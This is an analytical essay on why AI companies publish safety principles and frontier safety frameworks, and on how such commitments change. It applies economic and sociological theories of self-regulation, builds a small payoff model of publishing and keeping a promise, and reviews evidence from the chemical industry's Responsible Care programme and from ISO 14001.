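# What happens to companies that publish AI safety principles and standards: influence, expectations and costs

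## What AI companies publish, and what follows from publishing it

Since 2018, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published statements of what they will and will not do with them. Some are a page of general principles, while others are much longer and specify which tests a company will run on a new model and what it will do if the results are bad. At first, no law required this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

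A company that publishes AI safety principles or standards may shape what its rivals and lawmakers regard as normal. Critics, customers and its own staff can also quote the text back at it, and the company may have to pay for work that brings in no revenue.

### Four kinds of text

*Safety principles* are a company's general public statement of what it will and will not do with AI. The company writes them itself and can change them without outside approval. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" rival project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work). A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the rest to case-by-case agreements and named nobody outside the company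 to judge whether a rival qualified. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of five principles that OpenAI's chief executive published in April 2026, does not include that promise. Altman does expect that OpenAI will sometimes have to collaborate with governments and other developers, and he says the company will be open about when and why its principles change.

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy for finding, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. The company is again the sole author, but its commitments are far more detailed. In *Common Elements* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looks for components including levels of ability that call for new safeguards, security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), limits on what users can get out of the model, and conditions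 for halting a release. The oldest example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Enforcement is mostly internal, through a designated officer and the board, but this has begun to change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

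Companies also make *voluntary commitments*, public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own and are often made jointly and to a government. The fullest example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to manage the risks of their frontier models, to be accountable for doing so (which includes assigning roles and resources inside the company), and to be suitably transparent to outsiders. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state in it when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that threshold. The companies set the threshold themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". AGORA's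 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the text as proposed and never enacted.

*Standards* are technical or management rules that companies can follow or seek certification against. Committees drawn from a standards body's members write them, so no single company controls the wording. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor can refuse a certificate and a customer can insist on one, so a standard can bind a company commercially before any legislature acts. Standards and companies' own commitments also influence each other. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text in which the Seoul signatories undertook to contribute to international standards and take them into account.

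### From 2018 to the first laws

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees had petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and dozens had resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google listed seven objectives and four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people. OpenAI published its Charter the same year.

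Companies' safety documents became more specific in 2023. In July a group of companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and on 19 September Anthropic released version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes it as the first framework of its kind. By September 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had relatively detailed frameworks, and the Seoul commitments had set a deadline for the other signatories to publish theirs. METR examined nine further policies in March 2025.

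That makes twelve, the same number Stelling and colleagues assessed later that year. The total depends on which documents count as frameworks, and METR left out similar ones from IBM and Samsung. Bengio and colleagues also count twelve, but they include companies that published *or updated* a framework during 2025. By then, lawmakers had started to refer to frameworks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and in California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act builds on them as well.

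The published texts change over time. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, so a claim about what Anthropic promised needs a date.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks are built on capability thresholds and if-then commitments. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. An *if-then commitment* is a promise that specific safeguards will be in place if a model reaches that threshold.

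Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, works through the case of a novice who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment takes effect if a model's step-by-step advice could give the novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing something catastrophic. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them.

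Neither safeguard is enough alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, even if they worked well on the company's own website. A developer that cannot manage both safeguards should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means halting development when the warning signs appear.

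The "if" is hard to pin down. The ideal test would give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then see who succeeded in making a weapon, but nobody can run that test. Developers mostly use easier ones, such as questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards that start when a model gets near the threshold. The companies mostly agree on the threshold itself. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published frameworks typically contain slight variations on the question of whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

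Anthropic had to apply its version in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold, but switched on the stronger safeguards anyway. Additional AI classifiers screened what users typed and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, and limits on outgoing network traffic made it harder to copy a file as large as the weights without detection.

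A *pause commitment* is a company's promise to stop training or releasing a model until its safeguards are ready. Some companies' commitments are firmer than others. In the versions that the Carnegie primer describes, OpenAI ruled out deploying a model it still rated "high" risk after safeguards and ruled out further development of one it rated "critical". Google DeepMind wrote that it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", which allows it to add protocols instead of pausing.

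An *escape clause* lets a company relax its commitments, usually when rivals do not match them. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic broadened its own. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards global catastrophe. The second version of its policy let it do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It argued that a developer that stops alone falls behind less careful ones, and that the prospect of a costly pause had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. It kept the safeguards already in place and turned several stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company remained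 free to pause whenever it chose.

### Influence, expectations and unpaid work

Companies often say they publish safety principles partly to influence others. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had wanted from the start to offer an example others might draw on. The hope is for a *race to the top*, in which one company's stricter policy leads rivals to adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund think many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and therefore worry that others will treat Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 as permission to weaken theirs. Published principles can also influence lawmakers. OpenAI (2026) says that its principles shape how it engages in public policy, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out five principles for a federal-style regime of mandatory risk assessment, outside testing and limits on the pace of development.

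Publishing a commitment creates expectations that a company can fail to meet. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Bigger reversals do more damage. Some readers had taken the pause commitment as binding despite the escape clause, and Williams and Freund report that these readers lost trust in the company when it dropped the commitment. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covered an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed actions by Anthropic that included the February rewrite and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei answered with his own list, which included support for SB 53 and very aggressive filtering of biology questions. Staff can also hold the company to its published text,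 and Anthropic gives them an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches.

Companies also do safety work that no customer pays for. The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model (the first and largest stage of building it) by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new advanced model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, attributed the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Even this work usually has some commercial benefit. Securing a model's weights keeps them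 from terrorists and also protects the company's most valuable property from theft.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

A comparison between companies that publish safety policies and companies that do not would not isolate the effect of publishing, because the two groups already differed beforehand. Researchers call this problem selection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on AI risk to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. If Anthropic spends more on safeguards than its rivals, its policy may have caused the spending, or the same convictions may have led to both.

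Pressure on a company can also come before it publishes principles. Google's staff petitioned and resigned before the company had any, so if a study found more protest at companies with principles, the protest could have led to the principles rather than the other way round.

A second difficulty is that nobody can see what a company would have done had it published nothing. Anthropic might have put the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 without any policy, since a model that helped someone make a weapon would have been a disaster for the business too. The events of 2026 make the effect of publishing even harder to infer. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February and delayed a training run in November, a step Amodei described as proactive and not a response to any incident. Anyone who judged the company by its text alone would have expected a delay before the promise was removed, not after.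 Amodei's own defence has the same weakness as evidence, and he conceded to Calvin that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the costly decisions on his list.

It is also hard to tell whether a company that publishes a safety framework influences its rivals. Eleven companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, possibly in imitation, but most did so after governments meeting in Seoul had asked 16 companies for such a document by a fixed date. Anthropic's example may have shaped that request, or the governments may have arrived at it independently, and the total of twelve companies with frameworks is consistent with either explanation. As more companies adopt frameworks, fewer remain without one for comparison.

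## Theory: why companies bind themselves in public, and when they keep their word

Companies in other industries published codes and pledges long before AI companies did. Economists and sociologists have several theories about why, most of them developed with polluters in mind. The theories differ on whom a company is trying to influence and on whether it will do what it said.

### Promises aimed at lawmakers and rivals

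Companies can regulate themselves to prevent or soften a law that would otherwise pass, which is called *regulatory pre-emption*. (In American law, "pre-emption" also refers to a federal law overriding state laws.) In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), consumers who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. They do so only if the law would improve on what companies already do by enough to justify the effort.

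Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 12 to the public and that getting it passed would cost 5. If companies do nothing, the public gains 7 by lobbying. If companies voluntarily take measures worth 8, the law would add only 4, which is less than the cost of getting it passed, so the public doesn't lobby. In ordinary models of market entry, a firm deters a newcomer by making entry less attractive, for example by building spare capacity. Maxwell and colleagues point out that here, firms deter the public from lobbying by overinvesting in something that makes the public better off.

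The argument holds only if lobbying is expensive and the voluntary measures are real. It predicts that AI companies will make promises when a law looks likely, promise somewhat less than that law would require, and weaken their promises once the threat has passed. It also predicts that companies will prefer to promise jointly. In the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

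Companies sometimes want a law because it would raise their rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare this strategy with cutting prices to drive a rival out. A company that cuts its prices loses money at once and may never get it back. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in the market, because the rival produces less and the company can then raise its own price or sell more. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the company behind it almost nothing.

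Their model has one large, low-cost firm that sets the price and many small firms that follow it. A costly rule benefits the large firm if, at its current output, the rule raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that compulsory testing adds $10 to the small firms' cost of making each additional unit and $3 to the large firm's average cost. If the market price rises by $6, the large firm makes $3 more on every unit it sells. The price rises most when customers have few alternatives. If they would stop buying, the price hardly rises and the strategy fails. Even a rule that costs every firm the same can increase the whole industry's profits if newcomers cannot easily enter and customers will accept higher prices.

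AI safety work fits this theory imperfectly because the theory depends on the cost of each additional unit, while safety testing is mostly a fixed cost. Testing an AI model before release costs about the same whether a thousand people will use it or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs. Fixed costs can still matter because, as Salop and Scheffman say, a large enough rise in average costs makes some small firms leave the market and stops others from entering.

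On this theory, an AI company will campaign to make its own practices compulsory, especially those that cost it little and its rivals a lot. California's fines for violating a framework fall on large developers, so they would do little to hurt a start-up, though they could burden a large competitor that has spent less on safety. A rule isn't necessarily bad because a company would profit from it. Salop and Scheffman weigh profits against what consumers gain or lose but leave out harm to everyone else, and a rule that prevented a catastrophe might be worth having even if it made one company richer.

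In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, a company can profit from letting socially responsible employees correct a social harm. In some settings, it does best by lobbying for inefficient rules and then getting credit for being a good citizen under them. An AI company in this position would want the law to stay poor so that its own policy kept looking exceptional.

### Promises aimed at critics and customers

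Google's own staff, not a legislature, pressured the company before it published its AI Principles in 2018. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, Baron (2001) provides a theory of *private politics*, in which activists try to change a company's practices by dealing with it directly. Activists have influence because the public might support them. Baron separates three motives for responsible behaviour: profit, altruism and the activist's threats. Any of these motives could lead a company to publish the same statement.

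In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron and Diermeier (2005) model how an activist bargains with a company. The activist makes a demand, offers a reward for meeting it (such as public praise) and threatens harm if the company refuses (such as damage to its brand). The company gives in if doing so costs no more than the reward and the harm combined. If the reward is worth 2 and the harm would cost 6, the company will accept any demand that costs up to 8, so an activist who knows this will make a demand that costs exactly 8. After subtracting the reward of 2, the company ends up 6 worse off, the same as if it had refused.

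The activist does not know whether the company will give in. Threatening a company that probably will takes few resources, because the activist seldom has to carry out the threat. Companies with a reputation for being responsive therefore face bigger demands and heavier threats. The formulas in Baron and Diermeier's worked example imply that the threatened harm quadruples if the chance that a company will give in rises from 50% to 80%. Good behaviour also raises the standard that the activist demands, although in the same example the improvement demanded beyond the company's current behaviour stays the same size.

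In one of their cases, the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, wanted to target an American carmaker over climate change and picked Ford, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. It chose Ford partly because the company's chairman had supported environmental causes and the company had pledged to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles by 25% by 2005, then announced that it would miss the goal. Ford also had a single prominent brand to attack and the lowest fleet fuel economy of the American carmakers. Still, the theory predicts that an AI company that publishes principles and seems to care about them will face more demands than one that has never shown any interest.

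A company might hope to avoid a campaign by improving before anyone asks. This works if the activist can credibly promise to leave the company alone afterwards. Otherwise the activist can accept the improvement and then demand another just as large. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a company that foresees it has no reason to improve early. Even an activist who keeps the bargain cannot promise that other groups will do the same.

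The bargaining changes when an activist can afford a campaign against only one of two companies. Each company then has a reason to do slightly more than the other. Baron and Diermeier call the result a race to the top, but it is less hopeful than the kind AI companies have in mind, because each company is trying to make the other the target and both would be better off if neither had started. By Baron and Diermeier's own formulas, each company does less than a campaign would have demanded of it. Their claim that the race brings more change than a campaign against one company can be relied on only for the two companies' combined improvements, and only where the threatened harm is larger than the reward.

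Companies can escape the race by agreeing on a common code. The forest products industry set its own forest management standard, and over 90% of the industry's members took part. Citigroup and three other banks developed the Equator Principles for financing projects in ecologically sensitive areas. A company that has already conceded has a particular interest in getting its rivals to do the same. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network, its chief executive offered to call two competing banks and urge them to make similar changes. Anthropic's argument that rivals must share the burden of safeguards follows similar logic.

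Other companies may prefer not to be known for listening. In the same model, activists demand less from companies that look tough, so a company that would give in has a reason to imitate one that would not, for example by fighting lawsuits it could have settled. An AI company might therefore publish nothing, or attack its critics, even if its managers privately worried about the same risks. Baron (2012) adds a cooperative kind of activist, who uses expertise to identify benefits from a change in practices.

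Companies can also publish commitments to share in a good reputation. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat voluntary programmes as clubs that provide a club good, a benefit that all members can enjoy without using it up and that the club can keep from outsiders. Here the benefit is a *club reputation*, the credit that a company gets for belonging to a respected programme. A company could do the same work without joining, but outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a factory and would have less reason to believe a non-member's claims.

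Adopting a voluntary standard shows a company's commitment only if adopting it is hard enough. Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. Setting up the required management system and having an outsider audit it could cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 for each facility. The auditor might also discover violations that regulators would punish. Companies may instead declare their own compliance, although the standards body strongly encourages outside audits. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski add that a company's view of the benefits and costs is likely to depend on its economic and political surroundings, so whether the same standard is worth adopting can vary by country.

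A club can weaken as more companies join, because if every company belongs, membership no longer helps anyone pick out the better ones. But the public gains when more companies do the work, and each company would prefer others to pay for it. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) describes this as a tension between crowding inside the club and free-riding outside it.

Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI company commitment closest to a club of this kind, because an auditor can refuse it. The Seoul commitments gave 16 companies a common label but let each one set its own risk thresholds, so outsiders have little reason to trust them all equally. Club theory predicts that careful companies will want stricter entry conditions and outside audits, and will look for a new way to stand out once most of their rivals have joined.

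### Whether the work follows the text

The theories so far mostly explain why a company would make a promise. *Decoupling* is a gap between the policy an organisation announces and what it does. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why formal plans, departments and procedures had become so common when research kept finding that staff often broke the rules and managers often failed to carry out decisions.

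Meyer and Rowan answered that societies come to regard certain structures as the mark of a proper organisation. They call these structures myths because people take their value for granted, whether or not they work. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, and may also protect itself against claims of negligence. But following the official rules closely often gets in the way of efficient work, so organisations let their daily work depart from the rules. They inspect less and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith". This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who write the policy may believe in it completely while the people who build the product work to a different timetable.

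Applied to AI, the theory predicts that any serious developer will be expected to have a published framework, a responsible officer and a board committee. The documents should look alike even where the companies differ. The gap between text and practice should be widest where the promised work delays a release and outsiders cannot check it. For example, anyone can test a public model's filters by trying to jailbreak it, but nobody outside the company can see whether two people authorise each access to its weights. A company that decouples its practice from its text is therefore more likely to neglect its access controls than its filters.

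Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), take a more favourable view of the gap between what companies say about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what they do. They accept that the gap is common, but argue that such talk can itself change a company. When managers announce an ideal they have not reached, employees and critics can repeat it and ask what the company is doing about it, which may improve practice. If critics punish every mismatch, companies will learn to promise only what they already do, and their promises will no longer prompt them to improve.

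This requires someone who takes the words seriously and has enough power to cause trouble when they are ignored. At an AI company, that could be an employee with an internal reporting channel, or a safety team that managers hired because the framework called for one. A deadline can also help by making an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. Anthropic overran its testing deadline by only three days, which suggests the rule was not purely ceremonial, but it then adopted a longer interval, which shows how easily a company can relax its standard instead of changing its practice.

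### A worked model of publishing and keeping a promise

A small illustrative model helps connect the reasons for making a promise with the reasons for keeping it. All of its numbers are invented.

A company is considering whether to publish a pause commitment. Publishing brings a benefit *B*, which might consist of a better reputation, a milder law or easier recruitment. With probability *p*, a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold before the safeguards are ready. The company must then either keep its promise at a cost *c*, mostly from lost sales and lost time, or break it and suffer a penalty *R*. The penalty covers fines and also less formal losses, such as resignations and customers who no longer trust the company. A company that cares only about its own payoff will choose whichever is cheaper, so it publishes if

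B − p × min(c, R) > 0

and keeps its word if R > c. The table shows three cases, all with B = 10 and p = 0.3.

| Case | Cost of keeping, c | Penalty for breaking, R | Payoff from publishing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 50 | 20 | 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 | Publishes, and would break the promise |
| Strong penalty | 50 | 60 | 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5 | Does not publish |
| Shared burden | 25 | 30 | 10 − 0.3 × 25 = 2.5 | Publishes, and would keep the promise |

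With a weak penalty, the company publishes because it can break its promise at little cost. If campaigners or lawmakers triple the penalty to make the promise credible, the company would keep a promise but prefers not to make one. In the last case, rivals accept a similar obligation, so a pause loses the company fewer customers and costs it half as much. A penalty of 30 is then enough to make the company keep its promise.

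With these values of *B* and *p*, the company will publish only if either keeping or breaking the promise would cost it less than about 33 (10 divided by 0.3). Keeping the expensive promise costs 50, so the company will publish it only if the penalty is below 33, and it would then break its word. If the penalty is higher, it stays silent. No penalty will get it to both make the promise and keep it. A penalty high enough to make a promise credible can therefore stop companies from making it, unless the cost of keeping it falls or the reward for publishing rises. If *B* rose to 16, the company would publish and keep even the expensive promise under a penalty of 60, with a payoff of 1.

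A company that drafts its own text has a reason to keep the penalty low. Even with the burden shared, its payoff is 4 with a penalty of 20 but 2.5 with a penalty of 30. An escape clause can lower the penalty, because a company that uses it can say that it has followed its policy. Where the law requires companies to publish something, the same calculation applies to how much they promise, so high penalties may lead to vaguer documents.

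The theories explain different parts of the sum. Pre-emption and club reputation are sources of *B*. Decoupling is easy when outsiders can't see a breach, because *R* is then low, and a club's auditor raises *R* by checking for breaches. If Christensen and colleagues are right, publishing may gradually raise *R*, as more people come to expect the promised behaviour, and lower *c*, as staff build the tools to deliver it. A hold-up problem works against this, since activists who see a company honour one promise may ask for a more demanding one.

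The model has one firm, so the rivals in the last case appear only as a lower cost, and nothing explains why they would agree to share the burden when each might prefer to let the others pause. The model also covers only one period. A real company that breaks a promise can lose the benefit of future ones, which gives it a reason to keep its word even when the immediate penalty is small. Finally, the model allows only for keeping or breaking a promise, but a real company can also rewrite one before it falls due, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

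The assumption that everyone knows the costs is just as doubtful. In the weak-penalty case, a reader who knew the numbers could work out that the company would break its word. If such readers gave it less credit and *B* fell to 5, the payoff would be −1 and the company would not publish. Empty promises therefore work partly because readers are uncertain. Companies are uncertain too, since they cannot know what a pause would cost until they see what their rivals do. The company also partly controls *p*, because it runs the tests that determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic cited a similar weakness when it dropped its pause commitment.

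Finally, the model leaves out conscience. Managers who would pause anyway, because they thought it wrong to continue, lose nothing by promising to. They therefore publish whenever *B* is above zero, and keep their word even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

A published framework is consistent with every one of these theories, so the useful evidence lies in what happens before and after publication.

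The theories imply different responses to a bill that would make a company's own policy compulsory. A company that published its policy to head off regulation should oppose the bill or try to weaken it. One that wants to raise its rivals' costs should support it, particularly the parts it already complies with. One that mainly values looking better than its competitors has a reason to keep the law weak. Anthropic's record does not show which theory is right. It supported SB 53, which required little change from a company that already had a framework, but critics also point to the leaked draft bill. The details of a company's position would be more informative than whether it supports the bill overall. For example, support for an amendment that costs the company a great deal and its rivals nothing is hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

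Theories of pre-emption and of clubs also make different predictions about universal membership. Companies that want to prevent a law should recruit the stragglers, since one notorious outsider can revive the demand for regulation. Members that want a distinctive reputation should worry when everyone joins, and should respond by tightening the rules or adding an audit that weaker companies would fail. The growth in the number of AI frameworks allows a practical test of these predictions, but recruitment alone doesn't show that companies want to prevent a law, because they might also recruit rivals to make them bear the same costs. A better clue is whether early adopters also add requirements for themselves.

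The timing of promises can help show whether companies fear lawmakers or activists. Promises that cluster just before votes on legislation and fade after a bill fails are better explained by pre-emption, while promises that follow petitions and press campaigns when no bill is near are better explained by private politics. In general data on 2,010 companies from 1996 to 2004, Baron and two colleagues found that the effect of social pressure came almost entirely from activists and other private groups, according to Stanford GSB's *Social Pressures Affect Corporate Strategy and Performance* (2009). This gives some support to the private politics explanation, but where companies have headed off a law, there may be little government pressure left to measure.

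Demands on a company should also change after it publishes. If pre-emption works, they should decline, because the public sees less need to act. If Baron and Diermeier are right about responsive targets, demands should increase, mainly on companies that have already conceded something. Lawmakers could lose interest while activists press harder, so a study would have to count their demands separately. It would also have to account for the attention that large companies attract regardless of what they publish.

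Under Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, the gap between a company's published policy and its practice should persist for as long as nobody inspects the work, whereas under Christensen and colleagues' theory of aspirational talk, it should shrink as practice improves. But the gap can also close because the company lowers its promises, and a single audit that found policy and practice in agreement could not distinguish that from improvement. Telling them apart requires dated versions of the policy and a separate record of what the company did under each one.

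## Studies of older industries: who improves, who is targeted, who is punished

Too few companies build frontier AI models for most statistical tests of these theories, so the best evidence comes from older industries, where researchers can follow hundreds or thousands of firms for a decade or more. These researchers have studied whether companies in voluntary schemes improve, whether a good reputation attracts critics, and how people react when a company's conduct contradicts its words.

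### Do members of voluntary schemes improve?

The American chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 to repair its reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The public, except for people living within a few miles of a plant, didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company could hurt even its careful competitors. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000.

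In the United States, every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but set no targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. In the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Similarly, under most frontier safety frameworks, the company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them.

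King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of Responsible Care with non-members. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report how much of each toxic chemical they emit. The sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

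King and Lenox gave more weight to emissions of more toxic chemicals, judging toxicity by the smallest spill that requires an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of the former counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of the latter. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

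Large, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than others like them were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved their scores slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results are spread) each year. King and Lenox also found that after the programme began in 1989, the average non-member's yearly reduction in total emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's grew by less than 2.

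The safer conclusion is that members did no better, rather than that they did worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. When King and Lenox repeated the first comparison controlling for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The before-and-after result still held under the same test. The codes also covered more than emissions. Members might have become better at preventing accidents, but accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm.

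King and Lenox suggest that a code can work as a "smoke screen". Without a code, each company responds to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once every company adopts the same code, the good ones are harder to identify, and a company that has an accident can cite its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent. Another possibility is that critics left members alone and concentrated on non-members, which would explain why non-members improved faster. In that case, Responsible Care may have reduced pollution mostly at companies that never joined it.

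Potoski and Prakash reached a more favourable conclusion about ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They studied 3,709 American facilities regulated under clean air rules, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as out of compliance with the law, and estimated that certification reduced it by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The published margin of error is wide, from about 1 to 14 points.

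Most of that effect comes from statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Even this difference is uncertain, because Potoski and Prakash also give 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which is impossible if the uncertified 96% averaged 12.5%. Some facilities may also have been certified partway through the two-year period.

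The adjustment is meant to account for which facilities chose to seek a certificate. Those with a mixed record were the most likely to do so, and a simple comparison could therefore hide a real improvement. To isolate the effect of certification, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's emissions affected its legal record only by making it more likely to join. They defend this assumption by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork, not amounts of pollution. But a plant that emits more may also have more equipment covered by the rules, and so more ways to break them. They report that the result holds without the assumption, but the estimate then depends on the mathematical form of their model.

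Outside auditing is the most obvious difference between the two schemes. Responsible Care members graded themselves, whereas facilities certified under ISO 14001 must pass an audit every year. Plant managers and regulators repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits discouraged deliberate shirking. As they acknowledge, this is still a conjecture because they did not compare audited facilities with unaudited ones under the same standard.

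The schemes differ in other ways that could explain the results. ISO 14001 makes a facility set up a system for finding problems, which could prevent accidental violations of the law even without audits. The two studies also measured different things, and a company can obey the law more reliably without polluting less. That difference matters less because Prakash and Potoski later found that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average. Andrew King, who co-wrote the chemical study, reached a similar view about auditing from a wider set of cases. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he writes that the more successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective ones have pressure groups or the threat of a law behind them.

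Responsible Care itself moved in this direction. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by noting that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. King says a federal report found that his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. If so, outsiders with good public data helped bring about improvements that the association's own members had not.

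### What the chemical evidence implies for AI

There are too few AI companies to repeat King and Lenox's study on them. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,200 company-years of data for members of a scheme and as many for non-members. With six AI developers in each group, collecting that much data would take about 200 years.

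The effects of AI safety frameworks would also be hard to measure. King and Lenox studied one of the most thoroughly measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI harm has no unit of measurement comparable to a pound of arsenic. The catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are supposed to prevent are rare, like the chemical accidents that King and Lenox had to leave out. And companies rewrite their frameworks quickly. Potoski and Prakash could study a standard five years after its launch, but Anthropic revises its policy so often that it would be unclear which version had produced any improvement.

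The incentive does carry over. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on a whole industry rather than on the firm responsible. Similarly, an AI company that cuts corners can damage the whole industry's reputation, including its rivals'. King and Lenox add that a trade association concerned mainly with reputation can protect its members by changing public opinion without fixing the underlying problem. A fishermen's union can't do this, because its members go hungry if the fish run out. AI companies are somewhere in between, because most of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people, but a bad enough catastrophe would also hurt the company's own staff.

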